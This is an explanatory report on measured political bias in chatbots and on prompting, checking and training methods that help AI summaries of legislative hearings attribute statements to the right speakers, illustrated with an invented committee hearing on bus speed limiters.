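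According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, almost a quarter of the chatbots' answers failed the neutrality test. Most of the failures by three of the chatbots leaned left, while most of Grok's leaned right.

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures, all topics | Direction on election prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left, 16 to 1 | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | Left, 5 to 1 | 90% left |
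| Claude | 41% | Left, 13 to 1 | 100% left |
| Grok | 43% | Right, 4 to 1 | 76% right |

The ratios don't show how often each chatbot failed, because 16 to 1 could come from 17 biased answers or several hundred. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give the counts. ChatGPT had the most lopsided failures but by far the fewest factual errors, so political lean and inaccuracy did not go together.

One pair of prompts presented voter ID laws first as protecting democracy and then as threatening it. ChatGPT agreed with each framing, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both framings without endorsing either. ChatGPT's failure matters more for a legislature, where the staff of opposing members may ask the same tool about the same hearing in very different words.

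The most quoted NewsBench result is that 90% of answers about elections failed in some way. That figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and poor choice of sources, such as foreign state media. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error.

At least one of the errors was a misattribution. Claude credited two quotations about the Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR, the source, had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva, his daughter and successor. Both are Democrats, so the error favoured neither party, but similar errors could occur in summaries of any committee where two members share a surname.

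Developers also publish tests of their own models. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to defend the Republicans'. A judge model assesses whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Over 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%).

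Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second judge, its verdicts matched Claude's 92% of the time, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. The two judges differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do the task in the prompt. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions for its chatbot, which call for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no standing instructions.

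In 2026, Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, still include a section on political bias and even-handedness. In April, before the US midterm elections, Anthropic also tested whether its models looked up current information when users asked about candidates and key races. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. Searching helps the models avoid outdated names, but the test didn't measure how they treat the parties.

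OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
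- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to answer for no good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the most biased of which scored 0.138. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' neutrality more than charged conservative prompts did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

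*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares how models and political parties voted on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models consistently took centre-left and progressive positions and were biased against right-wing conservative parties. These results held when the researchers reworded the prompts.

### Why a lean does not prove skewed attribution

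A model has to choose a position when it votes on a motion, but it has to report other people's positions when it summarises the debate. A model that favours the motion could still report its opponents' positions fully and correctly, as a court reporter with strong political views can produce an accurate transcript. A model with no political preference can still produce a summary that favours one party because of the speaking order.

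The published results suggest that the political lean of a chatbot's opinions doesn't closely match the party skew in its summaries. ChatGPT's neutrality failures in NewsBench were even more one-sided than Claude's, but the European Parliament study found a party gap for the Claude models and none for GPT-5. Gemini's failures leaned left by five to one, yet Chrome's summaries, which Gemini writes, were 77.2% accurate for left-leaning outlets and 76.9% for right-leaning ones. The studies used different versions of these models, so the comparison is rough. But a legislature could easily choose the wrong summariser if it picked the chatbot with the most neutral opinions.

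A model's political lean could still skew its summaries in at least three ways. The model might give more weight to one side's arguments and include more of them. It might adopt one side's vocabulary, for example by writing "undocumented immigrants" when the speaker said "illegal aliens". Or it might present claims that fit its lean as facts while attributing the others to a speaker. Two items in OpenAI's test are close to these errors: uneven coverage is similar to omission, and expressing a political view without attributing it to anyone is similar to attribution loss. A model that does badly on these items is worth testing further, but only a test on transcripts can show whether it treats speakers unequally.

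Researchers could test the connection directly by giving a dozen models political questions to answer and hearings to summarise. If the models that lean furthest in their answers also have the largest party gaps in recall, after adjusting for speaking order and length, then the political questions, which are the easier test to run, would be a useful warning sign. The European Parliament study covered five models, which is too few to establish this relationship.

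### What counts as neutral

Evaluators also disagree about how to recognise a lean. One approach is to ask the public. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did.

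Agreement between the parties makes this more convincing than complaints from one side, but perception is an imperfect standard. Many readers would reasonably see an answer about the death penalty as left-leaning if it cited only the risk of executing innocent people. They might also see an answer that accurately reported a scientific consensus as left-leaning. Hall accepts that what people see as neutral may not be factually correct, and calls neutrality "not a panacea".

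The choice of measure can change which way a model appears to lean, as the results for Grok show. Raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study judged the models from xAI, the company behind Grok, to be the second most left-leaning. Anthropic's test put Grok 4 among the most even-handed models, while Grok's failures in NewsBench mostly leaned right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok had moved to the right on one political quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on another. xAI changed Grok during this period, which probably explains some of these differences, but the two quiz results disagree even though they come from the same set of tests.

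Quizzes are probably the weakest of these measures. The Brookings researchers had to press several chatbots to choose an answer, and Gemini consistently refused. Few people ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Brookings acknowledges these limits and calls for a shared industry standard because it considers developers' own tests opaque. That criticism is fair to OpenAI, which described its method without giving others a way to reproduce it, but less fair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and its instructions for the judge.

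Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models will lean left if developers succeed in training them to be harmless and honest, and that this lean is not a fault. In his account, harmlessness in practice means avoiding discrimination and exclusion, central concerns of the left, while developers write little in their guidelines about values that conservatives tend to emphasise, such as authority, loyalty and sanctity. Honesty means following the evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. He says researchers who call the resulting lean "bias" are in effect arguing against making models safe.

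His point about honesty is strong. A model that treated a true claim and a false one as equally credible would not be neutral in any useful sense. The argument from harmlessness is weaker, because both sides of most political disputes say they want to prevent harm. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a child, and supporters of strict border controls often cite crime. Training a model to avoid harm doesn't teach it whose account of the harm is right unless the training already favors one side.

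Hagendorff writes about the views that models express. Even if he is right, his argument would not excuse a skewed summary, because a faithful summary of testimony from a witness who denies that the climate is warming still has to report the denial.

A US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to cover concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whatever the order means for a chatbot's own opinions, a summary of a hearing has to use these terms if the witnesses' testimony depended on them. A vendor that trained a model to avoid them would create the kind of skew the order is supposed to prevent.

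### How framing affects readers

Experiments show that the way a news report frames an event can change people's views. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one treating it as a question of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. People who saw the free speech version were more willing to tolerate the Klan's activities. A summary of a committee hearing on such a rally could produce either frame by choosing which witnesses to report, even if it attributed every statement correctly.

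In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans discuss political issues with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. People who talked to a biased chatbot tended to move towards its position, even when it opposed their party's. A short summary might have a smaller effect, because it gives a model less opportunity to persuade than a conversation does.

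*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is biased, so suspicion offers some protection. In the experiment, Republicans read a warning that chatbots may lean left because of their training data, and Democrats read that they may lean right. But such warnings may also make readers distrust an accurate summary, and they don't tell readers which speaker a summary left out.

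No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI summary that omits one party's arguments changes people's opinion of a bill. Xia and colleagues measured only how the browsers changed the text, and they list the effect of those changes on readers as an open question. In a fairly simple experiment, participants could read either a balanced summary of a hearing or one that omits half of one side's main positions but attributes everything else correctly. They could then say whether they support the bill and which side had the better case.

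The tone of the summaries should be part of the design. In the study Harrison describes, people trusted answers more when the model was instructed to be neutral, and those answers often included words like "balance" and "complex". A summary that sounds balanced but omits one side's best arguments may therefore influence readers more than one with an obvious slant, because readers would see no reason to check the transcript.

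## Reducing errors in the way summaries are produced

An operator can change the prompt, split the job into steps or add checks without retraining the model. The easiest change is to ask for equal treatment in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues tried this on the European Parliament debates by adding the sentence "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". The instruction had no significant effect on speaking-order bias in any of the five models they tested.

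The instruction also made GPT-5 worse at reporting speakers in the middle of a debate, a task at which it had been the best of the five models. By the study's regression, its score for such a speaker fell from 0.42 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 would mean that the summary had preserved the whole speech. The researchers don't explain the fall.

Other fairness prompts have had mixed results. *REFER* (2025) tested prompts that frame the task of summarising people's opinions in terms of frequencies. On one measure of bias, GPT-4o improved from 0.32 to 0.29, while the small model Llama-3-8B got worse, from 0.29 to 0.35. Operators should therefore test any such prompt on the model that will run it.

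A more reliable option is to generate several summaries and keep the one that scores best for coverage and faithfulness. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that this worked better than elaborate prompting for summaries of political perspectives. But generating ten summaries costs about ten times as much as generating one, and choosing among them won't help if they all underrepresent the same witness.

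### Splitting a debate by speech

Cunningham and colleagues had more success with hierarchical summarising, which works like this:

1. Give the model one speech at a time. Have it fill in a form with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the argument for it, any proposal, and two or three quotations.
2. In the one-level version, give the model all the forms and have it write the summary.
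3. In the two-level version, first have it write four separate summaries covering all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals. Then have it combine those four.

A plain summary takes one call to the model. The debates averaged about 25 speeches, so the one-level version takes about 26 calls and the two-level version about 30.

The next table shows the scores that the regression predicts for the first, middle and last speakers, in that order.

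| Model | Plain summary | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

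Using two levels flattened the curve by a statistically significant amount in every model, but a flatter curve doesn't always mean a better summary. Sonnet 4 reported middle and late speakers more fully and the first speaker somewhat less fully. Haiku 4.5 mostly reported the first speaker less fully, with little improvement for the others, so its average hardly changed.

The one-level version was much less dependable. It reduced order bias in GPT-5, made no significant difference to it in either Claude model, and made Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favour the last speaker far more than before. The paper's conclusion that hierarchical methods reduce the bias in all models is true only of the two-level version.

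Speakers of languages other than English still scored lower under either version and showed little sign of benefiting. Phi-4's party gap appeared only with the hierarchical methods, so an operator who fixes speaking order should test for party skew again afterwards.

### Why speeches may work better than chunks

Earlier attempts at hierarchical summarising had disappointing results. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, cut long documents into blocks of about 1,500 words, summarised each block and then summarised the summaries. They tested this method on 225 documents whose important content came late. The method worked well on scientific papers but seemed to harm summaries of other kinds of text. They suspect this is because scientific papers already have clear sections.

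A debate has clear sections too, since each speech has one speaker and usually one position. Splitting the transcript every 1,500 words can separate an answer from its question, or a paragraph from its speaker's name. If the model receives only Mr Teale's speech, it can't attribute his words to Dr Orsak. *MODS* (2025) applies a similar idea to collections of documents. It queries each document separately so that none dominates, and reports higher coverage.

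Speech boundaries can't be the whole explanation, because the one-level version has them too. Sorting the material by theme seems to matter at least as much. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test arbitrary chunks of the same debates, or speeches without the form, so their results can't separate the two effects.

Every extra step can also introduce errors. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, found that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify hallucinations, and that giving the model key source sentences alongside the summaries helps. For one novel, this raised the share of correct claims from 59.1% to 72.7%, but those percentages fit 13 and 16 claims out of 22, so they are weak evidence on their own. On US court documents, it improved a measure of agreement with expert summaries by only one or two points. Replacing the intermediate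 summaries with source sentences reduced that agreement, because the model focused too much on details. Adding source sentences also makes the inputs longer, which costs more.

Saving the intermediate outputs is worthwhile because operators can use them to find which step introduced an error. *VeriTrail* (2025) describes a method that traces a claim in the final output back through each stage and finds where an unsupported claim probably entered. If a witness's position is right on the form but wrong in the summary, the operator knows to fix the merging step.

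### Choosing quotations first

An operator can also have the model select exact passages from the record and write the summary around them. In the system that Tritella and colleagues built for the Italian Chamber of Deputies, the model inserts a placeholder with the position of each passage, and ordinary software copies in the words. All of the system's quotations matched the record because the model never writes them out itself.

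The system also writes a separate section for each parliamentary group and notes when it found nothing for a group. This works only if the search step finds the right speeches. On average, the summaries quoted 97% of the groups.

The Italian system may produce duller prose. Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, compared its summaries with NotebookLM's without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they gave the Italian system 4.27 for clarity and 4.04 for answer quality, and NotebookLM 4.51 and 4.30. Overall satisfaction was almost equal, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Italian system also ran on the much older GPT-4o, so any dullness may be due more to the model than to the method.

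One part of the design could cause misattribution. For each group, the software picks the member who appears most expert on the topic, judged by factors such as profession, committee seats and past speeches, and uses that person as the group's main voice. In the invented hearing on speed limiters, this could make Mr Teale the voice of the Plains Party, although he said he spoke only for himself.

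*LAQuer* (2025) compares ordinary generation with a method that selects source passages before writing. Each method scored higher on some measures of text quality. The supporting passages averaged only 36 characters per sentence, or about seven words, which makes them quick to check. But in a hearing, passages this short will often leave out the question that gives an answer its meaning.

### Attaching a reference to every claim

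A reference to the source passage lets readers go straight to the evidence. In the TikTok study by Hagar and colleagues, the tool that cited passages had the lowest error rate, though the sample was small and the tools differed in other ways.

Models are better at citing the right document than the right passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer questions and cite the documents and passages that supported their answers. On a set of biomedical questions, one model scored 58 out of 100 for choosing documents and 6 for choosing passages. Citing the right passage matters more in a summary of a hearing, which normally has only one source document, the transcript.

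Software can repair some of the model's inexact quotations by finding the closest match in the document. On another set of questions, that raised the same model's passage score from 13 to 62. When the system forced the model to follow the citation format, it gave up if an answer still broke the format after three retries, which happened about 40% of the time on one set of questions.

The models also cited early material more often. When they had five documents, 82% of their citations went to the first two. A summary of a hearing could therefore have good references for the opening statements but poor ones for the afternoon's witnesses.

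Citing single sentences can make references worse than citing longer passages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided documents, including government reports, into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. Four models did best with blocks of about four to eight sentences in most settings. Citation quality was a median of 40% higher with the best block size than with single sentences, while the answers were about equally correct. A sentence often depends on its neighbours, for instance when it uses "he" and the name is two sentences earlier.

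Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which counts a block as relevant if any of it supports the claim. Long blocks meet that standard more easily, even though the researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Still, longer blocks suit hearings, where a quote such as "I oppose them on city buses" is useless as a reference unless the reader can see what "them" means. The best unit to cite is probably a question and its full answer, with both speakers named and the key sentence highlighted for the human reader.

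### Checking and repairing the draft

The last measure is to have a judge model check each claim in the finished draft, and then repair or delete those that fail. The judge model's instructions should be strict, and those in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical records, are a good example. They require the judge model to find support for every meaningful part of a claim, watch for negations and qualifiers, and copy out the exact evidence before passing the claim. For a hearing, the evidence must also come from the speaker named in the claim.

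*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways to handle a claim that fails a check. An automatic checker flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in 916 answers.

| Response to flagged claims | Flagged claims saved | Flagged claims deleted | All claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 3,014 | 62.0% |
| Replace with a passage from the source, or delete | 766 | 2,248 | 71.6% |
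| Rewrite, then try a source passage, or delete | 1,372 | 1,642 | 79.3% |

Even the most conservative method deleted more than half of the claims the checker had flagged. Some of those claims were presumably true, since checkers make mistakes. In the Brazilian test by Fernandes and colleagues, deleting everything the strict judge flagged would have removed about 820 valid opinions along with about 460 unsupported ones.

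*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a more cautious method for news, which edits a claim only when the evidence contradicts it strongly enough, and then as little as possible. This protects good sentences but works poorly for attribution. If a summary credits Dr Orsak with Mr Teale's remark about a gift, nothing she said contradicts it, so the method would leave the error in place. A method for summarizing hearings should instead edit an attribution when the speaker's own words don't support it.

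Operators can also check the material before the model writes the summary. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract facts from meetings, check them against the transcript, build an outline and write from that. About 5% of the facts needed correction. A reviewing model then sent weak drafts back for revision. Hallucination scores fell from 3 or 4 to 1 on a five-point scale where lower is better. GPT-4o also did much of the scoring, so the scores could overstate the improvement.

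This method filters out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should", which is sensible for an office meeting. In testimony, however, the hedge may be the most important thing a witness says, and the filter might remove Dr Orsak's "I would not put a number on it yet".

Repaired summaries still need checking. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) proposes a method for repairing summaries but warns that such systems may miss unsupported claims or introduce new errors. It recommends human oversight where summaries may affect real decisions.

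### The invented hearing, step by step

No published study seems to have tested all these measures together on a hearing, but the invented hearing shows how they would work together. The clerk first divides the transcript into three passages. Passage 1 contains Ms Bram's question about the delay and Dr Orsak's answer, passage 2 contains Mr Teale's question about complaints and Dr Orsak's answer, and passage 3 contains Mr Teale's closing remark.

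The model then fills in a form for each speaker. This version has an extra row for reservations because the original form has no place to record what a witness declines to say.

| | Ms Bram | Dr Orsak | Mr Teale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The delay in trying limiters | The trial, types of bus, a complaint from drivers | Drivers' complaints, who gains from the bill |
| Position | For the bill | For limiters on long-distance buses, against them on city buses | Against the bill |
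| Argument | Limiters save lives and halved deaths on the northern routes | Crashes fell in the trial | The bill is a gift to the manufacturer |
| Proposal | Pass the bill | None | None |
| Reservations | None | Gives no figure for the trial; found no crash that supports the complaint | Speaks only for himself |
| Quotation | "This bill will save lives" | "I oppose them on city buses" | "It is a gift to the company that makes the devices" |

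Next, the model combines the forms by theme. Suppose its summary of the arguments reads:

> Limiters save lives and cut deaths by half on the northern routes. Crashes fell in the trial. The bill is a gift to the manufacturer.

The names have gone, and so has Dr Orsak's refusal to give a figure. The draft that follows has four claims:

> Ms Bram said, "This bill will save lives" (passage 1). Dr Orsak confirmed that limiters had cut deaths by half on the northern routes (passage 1). She told the committee, "I support limiters" (passage 1). Mr Teale called the bill "a gift to the company that makes the devices" (passage 3).

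All three quotations in the draft are exact, but the one from Dr Orsak is badly misleading. The draft quotes her as saying "I support limiters", when she said "I support limiters on long-distance buses" and opposed them on city buses in the next sentence. A string search would accept the shortened quotation, and copying by position would produce the same quotation if the model selected those three words.

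The second claim's reference looks convincing. A reader who opens passage 1 will find the words about deaths, but Ms Bram said them. A hurried reader may stop after finding the words and trust the claim more than if it had no reference.

A judge that sees the whole passage, with instructions to count only the named speaker's words, should catch both errors.

| Claim | Evidence from the named speaker | Result |
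|---|---|---|
| Ms Bram on saving lives | "This bill will save lives" | Keep |
| Dr Orsak on deaths | "I would not put a number on it yet" | Credit the figure to Ms Bram and add the refusal |
| Dr Orsak on limiters | "I support limiters on long-distance buses. I oppose them on city buses" | Restore both halves |
| Mr Teale on the gift | "It is a gift to the company that makes the devices" | Keep |

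This check can't find omissions, because it looks only at claims already in the draft. The clerk or a model therefore has to compare the draft with the forms, which shows that the drivers' complaint and Mr Teale's reservation are missing. The repaired summary reads:

> Ms Bram said, "This bill will save lives." She also said that limiters had cut deaths by half on the northern routes (passage 1). Dr Orsak said crashes fell in the trial but that she would not yet say by how much. She supported limiters on long-distance buses and opposed them on city buses (passage 1). She said the drivers' union had told her office that some members find limiters dangerous when overtaking, but that the office had found no crash to support this (passage 2). Mr Teale, speaking only for himself, called the bill "a gift to the company that makes the devices" (passage 3).

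It is about twice as long as the draft, so a strict word limit would force some of these details out again.

### When deletion favours one side

Some true claims are harder to verify than others. "Ms Bram said the bill would save lives" is easy to verify because it matches a short, plain sentence in the source. To verify a claim about Dr Orsak's position on city buses, a checker has to work out what a pronoun refers to and account for an exception. If one party speaks in slogans and the other in qualified objections, a checker may wrongly reject claims about what the second party said more often.

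Suppose a set of summaries makes 100 correct claims and 10 false ones about each of two parties, Coast and Plains. Each party has 125 main positions in the record, and each correct claim covers a different one. The checker catches 8 of the 10 false claims about each party, but it also wrongly rejects 4% of the correct claims about Coast and 16% of those about Plains. The software deletes every claim the checker rejects.

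| | Coast Party | Plains Party |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, before and after | 100, then 96 | 100, then 84 |
| False claims, before and after | 10, then 2 | 10, then 2 |
| Precision, before and after | 91%, then 98% | 91%, then 98% |
| Recall, before and after | 80%, then 77% | 80%, then 67% |

An operator who looked only at precision would see a large and perfectly even improvement and miss the ten-point gap in recall that the check created. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) gives a related warning about clinical summaries, where choosing the version with the fewest detected errors can reward a model for making fewer checkable claims.

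Plain summaries may already underrepresent objections. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) examined whether the arguments about each provision were on balance for or against it, both in two European Parliament debates and in summaries of them by Claude Sonnet and Haiku. The summaries kept the same balance as the debates for only 19% to 53% of the provisions, partly because they left out much of the opposing case. Deleting the remaining objections would make this worse.

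It is safer to prevent the software from deleting a claim about anyone's main position. It can instead replace the claim with the speaker's full sentence from the record, or send the claim to a clerk with the relevant passage attached. The operator should also log which side each rejected claim came from and have someone check a sample of rejected claims for each party.

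## Training models to attribute accurately

Training a model to attribute accurately could leave fewer errors in its first draft for later checks to catch. No published study appears to have trained a model specifically to credit speakers correctly in hearings, debates or trials. Researchers have instead trained models to summarise legislative amendments, cite documents, and keep track of who is who in chats and office meetings.

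### Building the training data

Official records are a good starting point because they name the speaker of nearly every turn, but human summaries to pair with them are scarcer. The Brazilian collection has 206 hearings with matching news articles. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) describes EuroParlMin, which pairs about 2,000 European Parliament transcripts with minutes.

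The articles and minutes used as training examples were written for other purposes. A journalist may add facts that did not come from the hearing, and a model trained on the article learns to do the same. Someone therefore has to check each attributed claim against the named speaker's words before training.

Software can then turn the checked summaries into faulty ones. These examples use the invented hearing on speed limiters.

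| Change | Faithful sentence | Faulty sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange speakers | Mr Teale called the bill a gift to the manufacturer | Dr Orsak called the bill a gift to the manufacturer |
| Reverse the stance | Dr Orsak opposed limiters on city buses | Dr Orsak supported limiters on city buses |
| Remove the name | Ms Bram said limiters had cut deaths by half | Limiters had cut deaths by half |

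*Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) describes software that creates faulty summaries by swapping speakers' names and adding or removing negations. It was meant to test whether a summariser assigns a higher probability to the correct summary than to the faulty one, but the same pairs can serve as training data.

Automatically swapping names can produce bad training examples. If Mr Teale and a colleague both oppose the bill, swapping their names produces another true sentence, which the model would learn to avoid. Other swaps, such as "Mr Teale, who runs the road safety office", are so easy to spot that a model can learn to reject them without consulting the transcript.

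Training a model on artificial errors can make its citations worse. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer its own citations to copies that had been randomly shifted to point to other sentences. On one set of questions, its citation score fell from 64.1 to about 42 out of 100. The researchers suspect that random shifts don't resemble the mistakes models make.

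Swapping two speakers at random could fail for the same reason. Imitating likely errors would be better, for example by crediting a questioner's premise to the witness or a remark to the previous speaker. A developer can also collect the model's own mistakes by generating several summaries of each hearing and checking them. *CLIFF* (2021) uses both approaches for news, swapping names within an article and taking faulty summaries from the system's own low-confidence output.

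The model could also learn to guess positions from party labels. If nearly every Plains Party member in the training set opposes regulation, the model can do well in training this way, but it will misreport members who break with their party. Developers can counter this by including plenty of dissenters and adding copies of the transcripts with the party labels swapped.

### Fine-tuning on checked summaries

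Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The model sees a transcript x and a checked summary y, and training makes each word of the summary more probable given the transcript and the words before it:

> loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss counts every word equally, even though in "Dr Orsak opposed limiters on city buses", an error in "Orsak" or "opposed" would do far more harm than one in "on". A model can reduce the loss a lot just by learning the usual style of the summaries.

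The French government used this method for LLaMandement, an early legislative system. Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA on 15,397 amendments, each paired with a summary that a civil servant had written for ministers' briefing notes. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the added weights were about 0.4% of the total.

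Ten fiscal drafters then rated summaries of 30 other amendments without knowing who or what had written each summary. LLaMandement's summaries averaged 15.1 out of 20, and the human ones averaged 16.5. An untuned LLaMA model five times as large scored 15.5 with examples in its prompt and 13.9 without them. The ratings varied so much that the smaller differences may not be meaningful. Fine-tuning mainly allowed a smaller model to do about as well as the larger one did with examples in its prompt.

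The drafters didn't rate attribution, and an amendment is a single text with no opposing speakers. The training summaries could even teach a model to omit attribution, because they start with a verb and name nobody, as in "Abolish the real estate wealth tax". That is fine in a briefing note that already identifies the amendment, but it would be attribution loss in a summary of a debate.

### Preference training on pairs

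In preference training, the model sees two summaries of the same transcript and learns to favour one. The common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses this loss:

> loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here y⁺ is the faithful summary and y⁻ the faulty one. π is the probability the model in training gives a summary, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the faithful summary becomes more probable relative to the faulty one. If the two differ only in a name, training mostly changes how probable the model makes that name, so the method is well suited to attribution.

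Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier, related method on dialogue in *CONFIT*. They trained models to tell correct summaries from faulty ones, which they made by shuffling nouns, among other changes. They also trained the models to judge whether two words in a conversation came from the same speaker. For the BART model, the share of summaries that referred to the wrong person fell from 37% to 17% on 100 chats. On 20 office meetings, it fell only from 35% to 30%, or from seven summaries to six. For a second model, T5, the share fell from 46% to 13% on the chats but stayed at 50% on the meetings.

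The collection had over 16,000 chats, most with two participants, and only 137 meetings, which had four participants and were much longer. The models are tiny by today's standards, so their error rates are of historical interest, but the contrast between chats and meetings is a reason to test any training method on full-length hearings.

*SelfCite* is a more recent example, and it needs no human labels. The model writes an answer and cites numbered sentences from a document after each statement. To score a citation, the software asks how probable the model would find the same statement if it saw only the cited sentences, and how probable if it saw everything except them:

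> reward = log p(statement | cited sentences) − log p(statement | the rest of the document)

Chuang and colleagues generated up to ten alternative citations for each statement and treated the highest-scoring one as preferred. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, using a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The model's average citation F1 on five test sets rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when it also picked the best of ten citations when answering. On government reports, training raised the score from 84.5 to 89.1. The answers remained about as correct as before. GPT-4o scored the tests, and none of the test sets consisted of political or legal proceedings.

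The preferred citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model at first learned to cite more text instead of better text. Padding the shorter citations with random nearby sentences fixed this. On one test set, the F1 score was 71.5 with padding and 60.5 without. Training pairs made by removing a speaker's name carry a similar risk, because the faithful sentence is always longer.

A drawback of this reward for hearings is that it favors citing the passage that led the model to write a statement, even if the statement is wrong. Suppose the model writes that Dr Orsak testified that limiters had cut deaths by half, an error that came from Ms Bram's question. Citing the question would probably earn a high reward. The citation would help the reader find the mistake, but the reward would not train the model to avoid it.

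*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* is the closest study in subject matter. It found that preference training on a model's own ranked summaries improved its accounts of political perspectives, especially their faithfulness. These summaries describe what a political side believes, so they don't test whether a model can tell which of twelve committee members said what.

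### Reinforcement learning with a claim checker

Reinforcement learning doesn't need ready-made pairs. The model writes summaries, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, training on a hearing could work like this:

1. The model writes four summaries of the same transcript.
2. A judge model checks each claim against the named speaker's words, and software converts the results into a reward for each summary. Suppose the rewards are 0.60, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.26.
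3. The software subtracts the group's average, 0.45, from each reward. This gives advantages of +0.15, +0.05, −0.01 and −0.19.
4. Training raises the probability of the summaries with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

In symbols, training maximises the average over the group of:

> min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

A is the advantage, and w is the summary's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function removes any gain from moving w much beyond 1 in a single update. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

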